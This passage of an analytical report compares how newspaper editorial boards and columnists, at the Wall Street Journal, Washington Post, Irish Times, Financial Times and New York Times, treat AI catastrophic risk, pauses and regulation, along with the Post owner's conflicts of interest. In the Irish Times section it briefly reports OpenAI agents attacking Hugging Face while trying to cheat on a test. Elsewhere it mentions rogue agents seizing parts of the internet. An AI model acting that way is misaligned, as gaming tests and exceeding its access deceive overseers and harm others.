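The board was dismissive of the larger fears. It wrote that the encyclical "mostly recites the most pessimistic prophecies" and largely ignores benefits such as faster and cheaper drug development. It also argued that new technologies have spread information and raised living standards as they became common, especially for the poor, and that the internet has helped people under repressive governments share what they know. This is a good argument against assuming that a new technology will make most people worse off, but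 it is weaker against the fear of losing control of AI, because the printing press could not act on its own.

The board objected mainly to the Pope's remedy. He had criticised relying solely on the free market, and the board answered that nobody does, since Western governments take as much as half of national income and regulate nearly every part of business. The Pope wanted rules for algorithms that affect lending, hiring and access to services, and he wanted taxes, social protection and industrial policy to make the results fairer. The board replied that government control would probably concentrate power even more, and that regulation "tends to protect incumbents and retard competition". It also compared his proposals to those of opponents of capitalism, naming Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

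None of this is surprising given the board's long-standing principles of free trade and low taxes. In the passages the two bloggers quote, the board doesn't support any particular safeguard, even against the harms it found hard to dispute. A tougher privacy law, for example, would fit the board's concession about privacy, but its general case against regulation weighs against such a law.

The Journal's opinion staff took a slightly softer line on video. *The Pope's Take on Artificial Intelligence*, a segment of the programme Journal Editorial Report, carried the caption "Pope Leo XIV's concerns are right. His solution isn't." If his concerns are right, the pessimistic prophecies can't all be wrong. But columnists and board members debate on the programme, so a caption for it doesn't commit the paper the way an editorial does.

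The editorial about the Pope is also only indirect evidence of what the board thinks about a pause. The board was arguing against rules for lending and hiring, which governments would apply to products in everyday use for as long as those products existed, not against a temporary halt to training. It might oppose a halt for similar reasons, since officials would have to enforce it and it might preserve the lead of whichever companies were ahead when it began. But the board could also decide that a short emergency measure differs from permanent supervision, as some people who dislike regulation do in wartime. Editorials on the 2023 letter, California's AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53, whether federal law should override state AI laws, or Amodei's call for pacing would be better evidence of the board's views on those questions than this one.

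### Where they conflict

Of Noonan's AI columns described above, the one about the tsunami ran closest in date to the editorial, about three and a half months before it. The table compares that column with the editorial on the four questions.

| Question | Noonan, February 2026 | The board, May 2026 | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Immense, from lost jobs to AI-designed weapons, with perhaps nowhere safe | Some real harms, but the Pope repeats the gloomiest forecasts and neglects the benefits | Yes, in degree |
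| Timing | Already under way, and faster than AI's builders expected | No view in the quoted passages | Unknown |
| Remedy | None proposed | Against more regulation | No |
| Trust | Doubts the builders' motives and their control over AI | Doubts governments; no view quoted on the companies' warnings | Not directly |

Noonan and the board disagree about the danger, but their views don't strictly contradict each other. Noonan wrote of "resigned terror", while the board thought the Pope was too gloomy. But she admitted she didn't know how things would turn out, and the board did not deny they could turn out badly. A reader could just about accept both views by thinking that AI is frightening and that the Pope's account of it was one-sided.

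The two texts do not conflict on the remedy, the issue that made this pair of opinions well known, because Noonan did not offer one. Her other columns don't establish a conflict either. She called for a pause three years before the editorial. Her September column contains proposals the board would probably dislike, above all if the government enforced the condition on sales. But the summer's break-ins, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came between May and late September, so under the rule about dates, the May editorial can't represent the board's view in September.

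The Journal's columnist and editorial board have a documented but mild disagreement about the danger of AI. They probably also disagree about the remedy, but this is unproven. An editorial from the autumn of 2026 that opposed a halt or mandatory testing would confirm the second disagreement.

The disagreement would be hard to resolve even with more editorials, because Noonan and the board differ on whom to trust. Both fear concentrated power, but she expects a few ambitious executives to hold it, while the board expects the state to. A person could hold both fears, but they lead to different policies. If private companies are the greater threat, even a clumsy government is useful if it stops them. If the government is the greater threat, competition between companies is the protection, and a pause would weaken it.

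Noonan and the board don't appear to have answered each other in print. The board's editorial argued with the Pope and mentioned Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, but the passages the two bloggers quote don't mention Noonan. Noonan often cites the Journal. In 2023 she drew on its Instagram reporting and on a guest article by Kissinger, in 2025 she named two of its reporters, Chip Cutter and Sebastian Herrera, and in September 2026 she mentioned its report on the international framework. She doesn't cite a Journal editorial in any of those columns.

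In the September column carried by Mint, Noonan wrote that it is "cheap" to imply that people who warn about AI are cranks, operatives and left-wingers. She was talking about Trump, but the remark comes close to criticizing her own board, which had compared the Pope's proposals to those of two left-wing politicians four months earlier. Noonan, a conservative who once wrote speeches for Ronald Reagan, is a counterexample to the idea that only the left worries about AI. She conceded that the Democrats had moved to claim the issue and would probably gain from it in November.

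### The Journal's other columnists

The Journal's columnists do not all share Noonan's alarm. Jason Riley, who is also a senior fellow at the conservative Manhattan Institute, sounds much more like the board in *The Biggest AI Risk Is Foolish, Fear-Driven Policies*. He argued in the Journal in 2025 or later that AI had not lived up to the hype. It had not cured cancer or doubled the human lifespan, he wrote, and it did not justify "radical redistribution or draconian regulations".

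Riley relied on Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Nobel laureate. In a 2024 paper, Acemoglu estimated that AI could profitably take over about 5% of tasks within ten years, raising world output by roughly 1%. He also thought AI was nowhere near rivalling human creativity, because real work depends on tacit knowledge and on applying what one knows to a particular problem, while models learn only what people train them to learn.

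If Acemoglu's estimate is right, it undermines the case for redistribution, since there would be little extra wealth to share and few displaced workers to help. Riley's position therefore conflicts with Noonan's column of August 2025, which assumed severe job losses. The estimate is much less relevant to catastrophic risk. Nuclear weapons are dangerous even though they add almost nothing to economic output, and a model that automates 5% of tasks could still help someone make a biological weapon. The claim about creativity has also held up poorly. By October 2026 Noonan could mention in passing, as uncontroversial, that AI solves mathematical problems.

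Barton Swaim, who writes for the Journal's opinion pages, was also unimpressed by the encyclical. According to *AI*, The Week's roundup of reactions, he treated Pope Leo as a "doomer", a mocking word for people who expect AI to end in disaster, but credited him with "genuine concern" about AI's harmful uses.

Mint ran an earlier sceptical column, again without a byline, in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken stock markets by building a competitive chatbot cheaply. Holman Jenkins, the board member and columnist, may have written it, but nothing confirms this, so it can't count as evidence of his views. The writer doubted that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would lead to superintelligence, but added that this instinct was "probably not worth much". The writer's better argument was that experts tend to overestimate how quickly their own field will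 advance, and that specialist forecasters were less confident that superintelligence was near.

The columnist who wrote about DeepSeek also thought that the technology was spreading too widely for either the United States or China to keep a lasting lead, and that each could harm itself with too much government control or the wrong kind. The point about the technology's spread is a more useful challenge to Noonan than the doubts about superintelligence. If an outsider using a hedge fund's money could nearly match the leading American laboratories, a halt agreed among Altman, Amodei and Musk would leave out some of the people who most needed to stop. Noonan's 2023 suggestion of a World Congress might have included them, but in September 2026 she appealed to three Americans.

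## The Washington Post: a board whose principles the owner set

The Journal's editorial board has firm principles, but the columnist Peggy Noonan doesn't have to follow them. At The Washington Post, the owner, Jeff Bezos, set principles in February 2025 for the whole opinion section, including columnists. The Post's board has since attacked several proposals to slow the building of AI. No clear case has emerged of a Post columnist contradicting the board about catastrophic risk, but this is hard to interpret because Bezos's principles apply to columnists too.

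### Two pillars

Bezos, who founded Amazon and bought the Post in 2013, announced the change in a note to staff on February 26, 2025. The opinion section would publish pieces every day "in support and defense of two pillars: personal liberties and free markets". It would also cover other topics, but "viewpoints opposing those pillars will be left to be published by others". Nieman Lab's *Jeff Bezos declares opinions questioning “free markets” no longer welcome* (2025) quotes the note at length. He explained that a newspaper might once have seen a broad range of opinion as a service to its readers, but that today "the internet does that job".

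The pillars are ordinary, and the Journal's board has stood for something similar for decades. The second part of the instruction set the Post apart, because it ruled out opposing views in signed columns and guest essays as well as in editorials. Whether an owner may narrow a paper's range of opinion this way is a separate question from how the rule affected the Post's commentary on AI.

Taken literally, the rule doesn't stop columnists from warning about AI, since a columnist could believe that AI might kill everyone without opposing free markets or personal liberty. It probably restricts the policies they can recommend more than the fears they can express. A government-enforced pause, for example, would forbid companies to build a product they want to build. A libertarian could still argue that the law should stop companies from endangering other people, and that a halt would protect liberty,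 but the Post's opinion editor would decide whether to print that column.

### The people who left

David Shipley held that job when Bezos sent the note. Bezos had invited him to lead the new section, but told him that any answer short of "hell yes" had to be "no", according to Daring Fireball's *Jeff Bezos Takes Control of the Washington Post's Opinion Pages* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported that day that Shipley, whom Bezos had recruited from Bloomberg in 2022, chose to resign.

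His successor, Adam O'Neal, a former correspondent for The Economist and editorial writer at the Journal, took over in the summer. In his first email to the staff, he wrote that "simply being reconciled to these changes is not enough" and that he wanted people who were enthusiastic about them. The email appears in *What's Happened to the WaPo Opinion Page Since Bezos Took the Wheel?*, a review on the progressive news site Common Dreams that is hostile but useful for its dates and quotations.

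The review names more than ten writers who left, including Eugene Robinson, Dana Milbank, Catherine Rampell, Jonathan Capehart and Perry Bacon Jr. It links their departures to O'Neal's arrival, but also reports that many took generous buyouts, which some had been considering before he was hired. The Post also fired the columnist Karen Attiah in September 2025.

Ruth Marcus, a columnist and former deputy editor of the editorial page, is the clearest case of someone leaving over the instruction. She resigned in 2025, saying that the publisher, Will Lewis, had refused to publish her column about the section's new direction. In her resignation letter, she warned that readers would stop trusting that "columnists are writing what they believe, not what the owner has deemed acceptable", according to Folkenflik's 2025 NPR report, *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*. Her column was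 about the Post, not AI, but the episode suggests that management was willing to block a staff columnist's work as well as choose the board's positions.

### The board's editorials on AI

The Post's recent editorials on AI are easier to characterise than its earlier ones, because critics who have reviewed the page since Bezos's instruction concentrate on what it has published under O'Neal. A fair comparison would start with any editorials the board wrote about the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and about SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether Bezos turned the board against AI safety, because it may already have been sceptical.

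The later editorials consistently favour building. In October 2025 the board supported the military's plan for small nuclear reactors, a technology that Amazon hopes will power its data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Three days later it urged Washington, D.C., to approve self-driving cars faster, under a headline that called safety "a phony excuse". In November, *WaPo Defends Data Centers* (Tucker, 2025) criticised the Post for defending data centres while electricity prices were rising.

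The board then began to criticise Senator Bernie Sanders regularly. Early in 2026 it called his proposal for a national moratorium on building new AI data centres his "worst idea yet". According to Common Dreams, the editorial praised the "mind-blowing amounts of information" that data centres can process, accused politicians of fearmongering about water use and environmental damage, and said Sanders should "be ecstatic about how much AI can help workers". The Patriot Post (2026), a conservative site, quoted the editorial's line that a ban "would make the Luddites look good". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s because they feared for their livelihoods.

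On March 25, the day Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium as a bill, the board published another editorial, calling it Sanders's "dumbest idea" and him "the leading Luddite of the 2020s". The board wrote about Luddites again on April 8, after someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". It wrote that the shooting showed how "opposition to artificial intelligence can metastasize into an irrational frenzy". One gunman is poor evidence about such a broad movement. According to a poll Common Dreams cites, at least seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre near their home.

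The passages that critics quote from these editorials don't address the possibility that AI causes mass death or escapes human control. The closest they come is a complaint about "AI doomerism" in the "worst idea yet" editorial. The board was probably dismissing the fear of catastrophe along with the others, but it gave no argument there about how likely a catastrophe is.

### The editorial closest to catastrophic risk

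On April 29, 2026, Sanders held a panel at the Capitol about the danger AI poses to humanity's survival. The speakers included MIT physicist Max Tegmark and University of Montreal AI researcher David Krueger. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and others joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Sanders said the world's richest people were building "a runaway train with no brakes".

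The Post's board replied the next day with an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". It compared the invitation to Sanders's friendliness towards the Soviets and Fidel Castro in the 1980s, and accused him of bringing in two Chinese academics to urge Americans to "slow-roll our pursuit of artificial intelligence". It added, "Of course that's what Beijing wants Washington to do."

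This is a reasonable objection to the United States slowing down alone, since China would gain if it didn't stop too, but it's a weak objection to an agreement that binds both countries. Countries make such agreements because each wants the other restrained, so China's interest in American restraint doesn't mean a deal would be bad for Americans. The panel was discussing cooperation. The newsletter Pekingnology reported that Sanders and the experts compared AI safety to nuclear weapons and pandemics, and wanted the major powers to find areas where they could work together on safety standards and preventing risks. The board could have argued that China would cheat or that nobody could verify compliance, but in the passages its critics quoted, it argued from Sanders's record and Beijing's wishes.

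So by the end of April the board opposed one remedy for catastrophic risk, slowing AI through cooperation with China. Its view of the danger itself is much less clear, since someone can think extinction is a real possibility and still distrust Beijing, as Amodei does.

The April editorial also doesn't show what the board thought in the autumn, after the summer's break-ins, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay on pacing. Amodei told CBS News that AI's exponential growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down", a phrase in the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. The board's earlier editorials suggest it would be unsympathetic to pacing, but it isn't clear whether it has taken a position.

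### A data-centre ban is not a pause

Sanders's description of the moratorium gives some reason to count the board's attacks on it as editorials about catastrophic risk. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The first finding in the draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. Common Dreams describes the ban as lasting two years, but the purpose stated at the top of the draft is to stop construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers.

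A ban on construction would still not pause the training of more powerful models. Companies could keep training in the data centres they already have and build new ones abroad. Better chips and methods would also let them get more out of the same buildings. Over several years a ban would probably slow American progress, so it is closer to a crude form of pacing.

People can also support or oppose the ban for reasons unconnected with human survival. Someone worried about electricity bills, noise or water might want it while thinking talk of extinction is silly, and someone terrified of AI might oppose it because it would push construction to countries with weaker safety rules. The board mostly answered the first group, writing about water, workers and economic progress. Those are fair subjects for an editorial on data centres, but answering those complaints does not address the bill's first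 finding.

The press has also blurred the distinction between data centres and AI in general. The Patriot Post called Sanders's proposal an "AI moratorium", though the Washington Post line it quoted was about data centres. After the Indianapolis shooting, the Washington Post's board similarly treated a note about data centres as opposition to AI in general.

### Looking for a dissenting columnist

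The record doesn't establish that the Post's board disagreed with Megan McArdle or any other staff columnist about how dangerous AI is or what to do about it. This holds for 2023 and 2024 and for the period since Bezos's instruction.

The evidence on data centres is better, and it points to agreement. Paul Farhi, a reporter at the Post for 35 years, reviewed its commentary for Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026). He could not find "a single editorial or opinion column opposing their construction" in the six months before June 23, 2026. In May, two opinion columnists joined the deputy opinion editor, James Hohmann, on a 50-minute podcast called "Why data centers don't deserve so much hate". Farhi did find letters to the editor that debated the building boom.

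To show that Bezos ended a disagreement over AI between the Post's columnists and its board, someone would have to find one from before February 2025. Many columnists departed, several of them left-leaning, and some might well have written against the board in 2026, but that is a guess. A columnist's politics are also a poor guide to their views on AI. Noonan, for example, is conservative and alarmed about it.

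The Post's columnists may be silent about catastrophic risk because they lack interest, agree with the board, are cautious about the two pillars, or have had an editor refuse a column. Readers can't tell which, so the silence doesn't show that the columnists agree with the board. At the Journal, a columnist who says nothing about a pause has probably chosen not to, since the paper has printed Noonan's call for one. Nobody has demonstrated a divergence between the Post's columnists and its board on catastrophic risk, past or present, and since 2025 one has been less likely to appear in the paper.

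### What an outsider could say

Guest essays don't count as divergences, but they give some idea of what O'Neal's section will print. On May 22, 2026, it published *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* by Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. Liccardo (2026) accepted that AI's risks range from privacy violations to help with making biological weapons, and added that a rogue AI agent could create other dangers.

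He thought ordinary regulation would fail because even the developers can't fully explain or predict what their models do, which limits how much any test can reveal. He proposed that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation identify the industry's best safety practices for each kind of risk, and then the models that meet them. The developers of those models would be protected from state-law liability for that kind of risk. The centre would raise the standard as practices improved, so companies would have to keep competing on safety.

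Liccardo only partly addresses a problem with this plan. If tests are too unreliable to show that a model is safe, they may also be too unreliable to show which model is safest. A standard based on the best current practice could also protect a company from some lawsuits for being the least dangerous of several dangerous companies, when those lawsuits might have made it more careful. He conceded that his approach would not eliminate the risk.

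The essay shows that a writer could discuss catastrophe in the Post and ask the federal government to act. It is less useful for finding where the limits are, because Liccardo's argument suits the two pillars rather well. He relies on competition, offers companies relief from state laws and warns that excessive regulation would help China. An essay demanding a mandatory halt to training would be a better test. The other guest pieces that Washingtonian describes supported the board's position. In one, a retired Air Force officer called data centres "foundational" to American military power. In another, the writer argued that opposing data centres would leave AI's benefits to the wealthiest.

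Critics don't always distinguish such pieces from editorials. Common Dreams lists six recent headlines from the opinion section and complains that "the editorials" fail to disclose Bezos's interests in AI. At least one of those headlines is from the officer's guest essay. The Post had the same duty to disclose its owner's interests when it published that essay, but the essay didn't state the paper's position.

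### The owner's interests and who disclosed them

Bezos has large financial interests in AI. He is Amazon's executive chairman and largest shareholder, and Amazon owns or leases hundreds of data centres in more than 50 countries. The company has announced plans to spend $200 billion on AI and robotics. Bezos is also co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI company that has raised $18 billion, and he has been seeking $100 billion for a fund to buy industrial companies and improve them with AI.

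OpenAI pays the Post to display the paper's articles and links in ChatGPT, and has also committed $138 billion over several years to Amazon's cloud-computing business, according to Washingtonian. Farhi found no mention of the Amazon agreement in the Post's commentary supporting data centres.

Sanders replied to the "worst idea yet" editorial. "What a surprise," he said, "The Washington Post doesn't want a moratorium on AI data centers." He said that Bezos owned the Post and was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics. The $200 billion is Amazon's money, not Bezos's own. That editorial did disclose the connection, but Ben Inskeep, an Indiana consumer advocate, cited the disclosure as an admission that the board was "a paid attack dog for Jeff Bezos".

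Other editorials disclosed nothing, or did so late. The table gives the cases that reporters and critics have described in most detail.

| Editorial | Subject | Owner's interest | Disclosure | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2025 | Small nuclear reactors | Amazon's stake in a reactor company, X-energy | None | Folkenflik |
| October 18, 2025 | Self-driving cars in Washington | Amazon's Zoox had just chosen the city as its next market | None | Folkenflik |
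| October 25, 2025 | Trump's White House ballroom | Amazon helped pay for it | Added the next day, without telling readers of the change | Folkenflik |
| Early 2026 | Sanders's "worst idea yet" | Amazon's spending on AI | Yes | Common Dreams |
| April 30, 2026 | Sanders's panel with Chinese experts | Amazon's and Bezos's AI businesses | None | Common Dreams |
| June 8, 2026 | Politicians who oppose data centres | Amazon's data centres | None | Washingtonian |

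The Post added the ballroom disclosure only after Bill Grueskin, a journalism professor at Columbia University, pointed out that it was missing. Marcus told Folkenflik that in her time the editorial page "never knowingly failed to disclose" such conflicts. The Post's reporters still disclose them routinely. They noted that Bezos owns the paper in a front-page story on June 7, 2026, about opposition to an Amazon data centre in Ohio, but the editorial published the next day did not mention it.

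These cases show that the board knew how to disclose the interest and often didn't. They aren't enough to estimate how frequently it failed to, because critics were looking for omissions and had little reason to list every editorial that included a disclosure.

O'Neal did not respond to NPR or Washingtonian. Olivia Petersen, a spokesperson for the Post, would not discuss particular articles with Washingtonian, but said the paper tries to remind readers of Bezos's ownership whenever an editorial refers to him or Amazon "in a meaningful way". She added that the Post's website states who owns the paper and sets out its policy on conflicts of interest. Under the practice she described, an editorial that supports data centres without mentioning Amazon would need no disclosure. The published policy is broader, since it commits the paper to avoiding even the appearance of a conflict "wherever and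 whenever possible".

### What the money can explain

The board's positions on data centres suit Amazon, and Bezos appointed the editor who runs the section, but this doesn't show that the board wrote those editorials to make him richer. O'Neal had already worked for two publications that favour free markets, and Bezos asked for people who were enthusiastic about his principles. An editor who believes in economic growth and light regulation would have opposed Sanders's moratorium without instructions from Bezos.

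Other boards reached similar conclusions, though Amazon's founder does not own their outlets. Bloomberg's board opposed taxes meant to slow automation, and the Journal's opposed the Pope's call for regulation. Both outlets have wealthy owners with their own interests, but those interests differ from Bezos's. Bezos may also believe what he says about markets. In October 2024, while defending his decision to block the Post's endorsement of Kamala Harris, he conceded that he was "not an ideal owner" when it came to the appearance of conflict, but he challenged readers to find one instance in which he had pressed the Post to serve his own interests.

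Editorials on subjects where free-market principles and Amazon's profits conflict would be more revealing. For example, a consistent believer in free markets should dislike tax breaks for data centres, but Amazon benefits from them, so an editorial against them would be evidence that the board follows its principles. The October editorial on nuclear reactors is slight evidence that it doesn't, because it called a government programme "a worthy gamble". But plenty of people with no stake in X-energy like nuclear power, and many free-market conservatives make an exception for the military.

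*The Bezos “Post” Editorial Page Has Become a Mouthpiece for Pro-Billionaire Propaganda* (Robinson, 2026) cites recent editorials as proof of how seriously the Post treats Bezos's instruction. Its examples, as Common Dreams quotes them, include editorials against minimum wage increases, rent control and congestion pricing. The first two positions are typical of a free-market board. Its opposition to congestion pricing is more surprising, since many economists who favour markets also support charging drivers for crowded roads. None of the three issues has much to do with AI or Amazon's data centres, which suggests that the board's outlook extends beyond its owner's interest in that business.

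An editorial on pacing AI development would be poor evidence of the board's motives, because financial interests could explain either position. A slower race might reduce demand for Amazon's data centres, but Sam Altman, whose company pays both Amazon and the Post, supported Amodei's call to slow down.

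## Other papers: alarmed boards, sceptical columnists, agreement and silence

At The Wall Street Journal, the columnist is more worried than the board. No paper has been found where the board fears catastrophe and a staff columnist doesn't, although by September 2026 several boards were alarmed enough to meet the first condition.

That September is the best month for comparing boards with columnists. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* dates Coxon's resignation to September 8, Amodei's essay to September 12 and Trump's post about a strong and smart president to September 14. Many editorials and columns followed within about ten days, so the rule about dates is much easier to apply to them than it was to Noonan and the Journal's board.

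### A guest essay that reads like an editorial

The Washington Times, a conservative daily, would have offered the reverse case, a board far more worried than a columnist, if its board had written "Congress must address advanced AI now". That article, published on May 21, 2026, warned that the consequences of inaction could be existential. In August the paper ran a column by the economist Peter Morici, who would leave most of the regulation of AI to competition.

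But the board didn't write it. The Washington Times (2026) credits the article at the foot of the text to Riki Parikh, policy director of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. It is therefore a guest essay and represents only Parikh's views. Morici may not be a staff columnist either. The commentary menu on The Washington Times' *American Antitrust Institute* page lists 22 columnists but not Morici, and it puts editorials under a separate heading. The pair therefore doesn't show a disagreement between a columnist and the paper's board, whose views remain unknown.

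The mistake is easy to make because the piece has a headline about what Congress must do, which is typical of editorials, and its opening paragraphs don't name an author.

Parikh made a specific case for regulation in his essay on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic gave it to a vetted group of more than 50 partners so that they could repair weaknesses in critical systems. Parikh thought the company had behaved responsibly but objected that no law had required it to. No federal agency could review a model before release, and no statute defined "too dangerous to release". He supported a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for evaluation and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. A narrower law could require companies to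 notify the government in advance and give defenders early access. The paper that printed the essay was willing to let its readers hear the case for mandatory testing, as the Post was with Liccardo's essay.

### Alarmed boards in Dublin and Delhi

The Irish Times better fits the first half of the reverse case, in which an editorial board is alarmed and a columnist is sceptical. On September 17, 2026, The Irish Times (2026) ran an editorial headlined "time for a pause". In the line beneath the headline, the paper called for international agreement on regulation and added that "the industry cannot set its own rules". On October 14, the day an international AI summit opened in Dublin, The Irish Times (2026) published another editorial describing the questions raised by AI's acceleration as "real, serious and potentially existential".

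The Irish Times (2023) had already called for a pause under nearly the same headline on March 31, 2023, in the week of the Future of Life Institute's letter. Noonan called for a pause at about the same time but later moved on to other remedies, so the Irish Times board has been more consistent on this point than she has. The danger the board has in mind seems to have grown, though. Its 2023 editorial opened with Isaac Asimov's 1942 rules for fictional robots, then turned to chatbots that get things wrong, spread misinformation or might encourage dangerous behaviour. People can want a pause for those reasons without thinking that AI could kill people on a large scale.

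"Pause" in the September editorial's headline may also mean only a slowdown, since the caption on its photograph of Amodei describes him as calling for one. The board clearly disagrees with Amodei about who should make the rules, as he wanted the leading companies to agree on common standards.

No Irish Times columnist has yet dissented from the board. Two days after the September editorial, a letter published under the heading *AI acceleration* (2026) argued that large language models are machines, "not some sort of disobedient animal that might go rogue", but a reader's letter doesn't count as a disagreement between a columnist and the board. Its argument also answers only one version of the fear, because a machine can do something its makers never wanted without being disobedient in the way an animal is. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to cheat on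 a test.

That detail comes from *Let AI safety catch up*, an Indian Express editorial from the same month. Its board wanted governments to use the moment to set safety standards "without strangling innovation". Amodei and Altman had offered access to outside evaluators, and the board proposed making this compulsory. It also wanted countries to cooperate against the most dangerous uses of superintelligent AI, such as cyberwarfare and bioterrorism, but admitted that their rivalry made this hard.

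The Indian Express board said it was "beside the point" whether the companies were acting from conscience or from fear of liability, because a technology developing faster than anyone can understand it is dangerous either way. The board is right about the danger, but the motive matters more when governments write the rules, since a company that wants to keep out competitors will ask for different rules from one that is frightened of its own product. The board's proposal is still fairly sound despite this worry, because outside evaluators with real access would burden the companies that suggested them.

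### Agreement at the Financial Times

On September 21, 2026, The Irish Times also published *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a long column in favour of slowing AI down. Martin Wolf, who wrote it, is the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times (FT), and The Irish Times reprints his work, so the relevant editorial board for comparison is the FT's.

That board had called for action days earlier. As quoted by The Week, it hoped the warnings would become "a watershed moment" for AI. It argued that the world should listen when executives who have been competing furiously to advance a technology decide it is time to back off. People generally give more weight to a warning that goes against the speaker's interests, and a slowdown would seem to cost these companies money.

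Wolf reached the same conclusion but didn't assume that the executives were speaking against their interests. He listed several selfish motives they might have: to escape a ruinously expensive race, form a comfortable cartel with regulators they control, head off outside regulation, or advertise their importance to national security. He called these suspicions natural. But an industry's motives for supporting regulation don't determine whether it is needed, and Wolf pointed out that banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy are rightly regulated because they can do enormous damage.

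Wolf wrote that it is rational to slow down when risks are unknown, possibly huge and hard to contain. He added that "we do not need to fear extinction" to worry, because rogue agents could take over large parts of the internet. His position is therefore easier to defend than one that depends on a 10% chance of human extinction, a number nobody can check. A colleague who thought extinction absurd could also support the same policy.

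John Thornhill defended safeguards on different grounds in his column of September 18, reprinted in The Straits Times. The headline was "Going faster will only slow AI down", and according to the summary beneath it, any disaster could provoke a furious public backlash and an overreaction by regulators. Someone who wants AI to advance quickly could accept this argument, since nuclear power lost decades of growth in several countries after its accidents. Thornhill blamed "immense vanity" for President Trump's claim to be the only control the industry needs.

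The FT's board and two of its best-known columnists were on the same side in the same fortnight. They differed in emphasis, most of all on the chance of success. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), a June column in The Irish Times that is almost certainly also Wolf's, concluded that AI is definitely dangerous, that governments should certainly try to regulate it, and that the attempt will probably fail. The summary above the column proposed a technological disarmament pact between the United States and China. The board's "It is time to act" sounds more hopeful, but the two positions are compatible, because an attempt can be worth making even when it will probably fail.

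In the June column, the columnist also answered people who had told him that only experts should comment on AI. He replied that democracy is a shared project and that everyone has a right to take part in debates about dangerous technologies, as they did after the invention of the atomic bomb. This is a good defence of a columnist's right to an opinion on the remedy, but it gives less support to a columnist's estimate of the danger, which depends on facts about how the models behave. For those facts, both columnists and boards mostly rely on researchers.

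No FT columnist is known to have dissented in those weeks. But two writers are only a small part of the paper's opinion staff, and a sceptic among the others may have written about AI earlier in the year or not at all.

### The New York Times board takes a side

The New York Times had considered running fewer editorials, but its board has taken a position on AI catastrophe. On September 18, 2026, a news aggregator credited the board with *Humanity Has Avoided Apocalypse Before* (2026), whose headline continues "Let's Do It Again". The aggregator's summary was that it is up to everyone, "through our government, to shape what A.I. becomes".

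The board compared AI with nuclear weapons, which countries tried to control after the Second World War. According to *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, an essay in the British magazine Prospect, the board argued that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". This view is very different from that of the Journal's board, which expects government control to concentrate power.

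Prospect welcomed the optimism but thought the argument relied too heavily on the phrase "once it decides to". People first have to recognise that a promising technology is dangerous enough to restrain, and Prospect doubted that they would. It drew on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima about a "Promethean gap" between what humans can produce and what they can imagine. We may know that some chain of events could kill everyone and still not feel it. Everybody can picture the mushroom cloud of a nuclear war, but there is no such familiar image for losing control of superintelligence. The benefits are much easier to imagine, because the people building AI describe them so vividly.

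This is a fair criticism, and the history of nuclear weapons strengthens it. Governments negotiated over them after two cities had been destroyed, and the superpowers kept adding warheads for decades after the first agreements. The comparison supports the board's claim that restraint is possible, but it gives less reason to expect restraint before a disaster, which is when the board wants it.

Thomas Friedman, who has been a Times columnist for decades, made the same point about imagination that month. Friedman's *It’s Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, reprinted by the Indian site DT Next, argued that the attacks of September 11 and the Covid pandemic had a failure of imagination in common. Experts had prepared for such events in theory, but few had really pictured them happening. He was writing just before a summit in Washington between Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and he set out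 what would reassure him:

- He would stop raising the alarm once the two countries began working together to defend water systems, power grids and the internet.
- He would feel real relief only when they and their AI companies had a long-term plan that allowed competition but set limits inside the models, to stop AI from causing cyber, biological, nuclear or financial catastrophes on its own.

While there is no such agreement, Friedman wants to slow AI down until people are sure they can control it. Like Noonan's demand for guaranteed safety, this condition could never be met if taken literally.

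Friedman wrote that he would rather be remembered for crying wolf when no wolf came than for being eaten by one. That is sensible if false alarms do little harm, but in the fable they ruined the boy's credibility, and nobody believed him when the wolf did come. A slowdown that proved unnecessary would also delay the medicines and materials that Friedman himself expects from AI. He could answer that this loss is worth accepting as insurance.

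Friedman and the board agree that the danger is real and that governments must restrain AI, but they disagree about how likely governments are to do it. The board promised in its headline that humanity could do again what it had done before. Friedman thought it would take "a miracle" for Washington and Beijing to cooperate as deeply as the worst threats require, and he considered the Trump administration "uniquely unsuited" to the work. His pessimism, like Wolf's, is consistent with calling on governments to try.

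One columnist's views can't stand in for those of the others. Ross Douthat asked the makers of AI, "Are you on my side?", a question Noonan repeated in February. It expresses suspicion, but someone who asks it could support almost any policy. Ezra Klein's position would need a separate comparison with the September editorial, based on what he wrote at about the same time. Kevin Roose, the paper's best-known writer on AI, was a newsroom columnist and had left by then.

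### Two columnists at the Los Angeles Times

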